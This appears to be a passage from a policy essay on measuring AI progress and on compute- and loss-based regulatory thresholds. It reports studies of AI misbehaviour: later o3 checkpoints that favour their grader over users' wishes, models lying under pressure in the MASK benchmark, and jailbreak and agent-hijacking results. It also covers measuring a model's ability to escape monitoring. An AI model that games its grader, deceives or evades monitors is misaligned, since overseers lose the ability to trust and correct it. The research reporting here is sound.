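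Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR thinks that AI tools probably caused most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025, which it estimates at about 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. But METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

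METR's estimate also uses a general index to infer how much AI contributes to research, so it isn't independent evidence that research ability rises with the index. If AI tools do speed up research, better tools are both a cause and a result of a higher index. A regression would find a strong relationship without showing which came first.

### Honesty, robustness and refusals

Some safety tests measure what a model tends to do, which doesn't necessarily follow from what it can do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely results on such tests follow general capability. They scored each model's capability by the first principal component of its results on common benchmarks, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety tests.

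Many safety tests turned out to measure mostly general capability. Models that did better on ordinary benchmarks also did better on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on a test of moral judgment. A company that had only trained a larger model could therefore report its higher scores on these tests as progress in safety, a practice known as safetywashing. Other results, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), followed capability much less closely.

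Two ways of scoring the same property could give different results. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, is zero. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model therefore looks more trustworthy when it is only more knowledgeable. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability closely, while the calibration error hardly did.

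*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from knowledge more carefully than earlier work. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked a model neutral questions to establish its beliefs, then pressured it to answer differently, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide. A model counted as dishonest only if it contradicted its own stated belief. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not more honest.

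Refusals of dangerous requests depend even less on ability, since developers decide what a model should refuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyberattack and dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Yet it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it during agent tasks. As AISI points out, anyone with the weights can often train refusals away, so even a good refusal score for an open model holds only until someone does this.

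*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that some tendencies may get worse as training goes on. The researchers took versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that had included no safety training. They trained each version to believe that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it would do. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader favored.

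Reinforcement learning usually raises test scores too, so capability and the preference for the grader probably rose together in that run. This is not a reason to expect the same relationship across companies, because the run left out the training meant to prevent such behaviour. A company that included that training might get an equally capable model with a different preference.

### How much warning an index gives

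On an optimistic reading, an index is good enough for early warning. A model that leads on general tests usually leads on cyberattack and written biology tests, and when the lags differ, they differ by about three or four months. The ECI of the best models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three months is about 3.5 points. Evaluators could begin full cyberattack tests when a model comes within, for example, five points of the level at which they expect trouble. If the index runs a little ahead of the domain, the only drawback is that they test earlier than necessary.

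The opposing view is that the exceptions are the cases evaluators most need to catch. One OpenAI model failed to solve Zero Energy and the next solved it every time, and post-training alone improved GLM-5.3's cyberattack ability. Missing a capability in an open model is also worse than raising a false alarm, because nobody can recall the weights, whereas a false alarm wastes some weeks of testing.

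The second view is more convincing for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and the first for deciding when to start testing it. Even for the simpler decision of when to start testing, the margin for error is small. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, and describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. If an index dated a new cyberattack ability three months too late, defenders would lose around half of that time.

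## Laws and company limits that rely on one number

The main laws that single out powerful AI models use raw training compute rather than a capability index, because a company can estimate compute before the model exists. AI companies have also tried measures that track ability more closely, first effective compute and more recently prediction loss.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. These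 duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after initial training. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used the same 10^26 figure.

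California's threshold of 10^26 operations probably no longer separates the strongest models from the rest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these set performance records. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far less, according to 机器之心. If Anthropic counts compute the way the law does, some of the best models in the world are not "frontier models" in California. Anthropic said "most", so it has probably trained at least one model above the threshold, which would bring the company under the law. But it would not have to publish a report for each of the models below the threshold.

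A fixed threshold also corresponds to more capable models as methods improve. At the sixfold yearly gain estimated in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 5 × 10^23 three years later. At a threefold gain, it would need about 4 × 10^24. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold. Legislators who want to cover models above a fixed level of danger should therefore lower the threshold every year, while those who want to cover only the few leading developers might have to raise it if those developers keep using more compute.

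### Why adding up compute misleads

The main concern of a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter is that developers now improve models in several ways, each with its own return on compute. Epoch AI noted that if better pretraining were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to ability. That stopped being true when developers added reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond at its high setting, against 48% for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME with reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as training its base model.

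Suppose one company pretrains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and does no reinforcement learning, while another uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Only the first model is above California's threshold. But if reasoning training is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by nine on science questions, as Epoch AI estimated for o1, the second model matches a non-reasoning model trained with 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP on those questions. On creative writing, where the multiplier is about 1, the first model should be better. A regulator could try to correct the total by giving reinforcement learning compute a larger weight, but the right weight would be different for each skill.

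Regulators' compute totals leave out some of the compute behind a model. For a distilled model, they typically exclude the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating such text took about 25% of its pretraining compute budget. The EU's rules count compute used to generate training text, but Biden's order did not. Neither counts the compute spent on reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. Tools such as a code editor or web browser add ability after training without using any training compute.

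Epoch AI still defends compute thresholds, but only as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to predict how capable they are. Companies decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and a FLOP means the same thing at every company. This defence is reasonable as long as the most capable models are also the ones that used the most compute. Kaplan's figures are a problem for it, at least at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because record-setting models now fall below that line.

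### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic tried to make its trigger for testing account for better methods. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to testing a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months regardless. Anthropic would track effective compute through the model's capabilities, for example its loss on a test set.

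The rule caused a public dispute in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company said the model had not reached the fourfold threshold, so the full set of tests was not required, though it ran some tests anyway. The new model was clearly better than Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best, and solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. Critics doubted that such a large improvement could be equivalent to less than four times the compute, and they could not check because Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

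Both sides could have been right. A gain measured by loss may be below 4 while the gain on coding is far above it, and the policy did not say which should count. Anthropic's later figures show how far apart the two can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same published loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores 10.5 points more on the company's index. If ten times the compute adds about 9 points, as in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a fourfold rise is worth 5 or 6 points, and 10.5 points correspond to a rise of about 14-fold. One yardstick says that nothing changed, and the other would have triggered the rule with room to spare. (The conversion is rough, since the paper's value for the benefit of compute could easily be off by a factor of two.)

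In October 2024 Anthropic changed the rule to require a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute in domains relevant to the risks, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The first condition can catch a large gain in a dangerous skill that a smaller general gain would hide. The second is based on time, so it doesn't require estimating a multiple, and it covers improvements that do not show up in the loss. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again around risk reports that it publishes every three to six months, which made the calendar and the company's own judgement more important than any multiple of compute.

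### Common limits based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on different limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not train models beyond them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers would have to reach a concrete milestone, after which they would set a second limit. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the steps that a model writes for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

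Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea the same day. A METR employee, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes this and argues that the numbers are useful even if nobody can compare companies yet, since the trend across each company's own models matters most at first.

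Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are not very worried about three of the four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. They say a third party could make losses easier to compare by creating one set of test text for all companies. Not knowing how loss relates to test scores, or how low it can go, makes it hard to decide when to impose a limit, but they think the case for slowing down is already clear. They are more concerned that loss leaves out the effects of later training.

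Companies' losses per token can't be compared directly, even on the same text, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. If two models predict the same document equally well, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token could be 0.77 and 0.59. A minimum allowed loss of 0.70 would stop the second company and let the first continue.

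Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. It is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same figure. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint, which is as much about conduct as measurement, is that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version would be unfair to them.

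### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his three reasons. The first is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could stop the wrong model. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

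His second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite as soon as a Z appears, yet it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version might work nearly as well. If a model gives a probability of 10^−30 to a symbol that makes up one in every thousand tokens, each occurrence adds about 69 nats, and the average loss rises by 0.069. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, that would hide more than five months of progress. A little further training could probably restore the symbol afterwards.

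Companies that want high leaderboard scores may train on the benchmark questions, but under a limit they would want to look weak, and leaked test text would only bring them closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities return. They worry more about changes with an innocent purpose, such as a new tokenizer or a model that learns to predict several tokens at once, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

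The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments (tasks with automatic rewards), and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger models despite the limit.

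This problem is the most serious of the three because better auditing would not fix it. How serious it is depends on how easily a company can swap one kind of training for the other. If reinforcement learning soon runs into diminishing returns without a better base model, the limit would still slow progress and the extra risk would be small. The evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities is too mixed to settle this.

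The AI Futures Project thinks a loss limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development. It would delay new abilities, and companies could amend it as they learned how people gamed it. The limit doesn't cover later training, which the group thinks makes it incomplete, but harmful only if it crowded out something better. The group also wants limits on the unused pretraining methods that companies would otherwise store up. Other proposals have a similar weakness. If companies move compute away from capability research, they can move it back, and if they delay releases, they build up stronger models in private. Larsen and colleagues estimate that companies would store up somewhat less under a loss limit than under a cap on general capability, because later training could continue. Someone also has to judge whether a company has crossed the line, and Pachocki doesn't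 say who.

### One crude number or several better ones

Kaplan would keep loss but add three measures: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Radar Digital reports that independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams.

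The measures become available at different times, and a company could understate each one in a different way.

| Measure | Earliest time anyone knows it | Easy way to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as a plan | Distil from a model whose compute doesn't count |
| Prediction loss | During pretraining | Weaken the model on a few rare tokens |
| Overall capability | After reinforcement learning | Test with too few tokens or poor tools |
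| Ability to escape monitoring | After reinforcement learning | Test against an unusually strong monitor |
| Speed-up of AI research | After months of use inside the company | Credit the gains to staff or extra compute |

A limit on planned compute can stop a training run before it starts, whereas the most direct measurements of a model's danger come last, when the company has spent the money to train it and may already be using it internally.

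With more measures, companies also have to agree on a test, a limit and a judge for each one, and on what happens when the measures conflict. If crossing any one limit forces a pause, and each of four measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%, assuming the errors are independent. If a pause requires crossing all four limits, a company can avoid it by keeping one measure below its limit. Some measures are also too imprecise for a sharp limit. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up ranges from about 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company had crossed a twofold limit. Anthropic's capability index relies mostly on private tests, which rivals have little reason to accept.

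Kaplan's set is still the better basis for deciding what a company may do with a finished model, because a single number would not show a dangerous skill rising on its own. An early, crude number is more useful for deciding whose training runs outsiders should watch. Current law applies the number to one model at a time, so a company can build a record-setting model below the threshold. Regulating organisations, as Epoch AI suggests, would avoid this weakness. If a company's total spending on compute or its revenue brought all its models under the rules, regulators would not have to work out what each method was worth in FLOP. SB 53 already uses revenue, but only for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold.

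A limit on a company's total compute for capability work would slow pretraining and reinforcement learning alike, so it would not push the company from one to the other. But the company would still decide what to call capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on and that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be almost impossible to game but would give the company no reason to move its compute into safety research.
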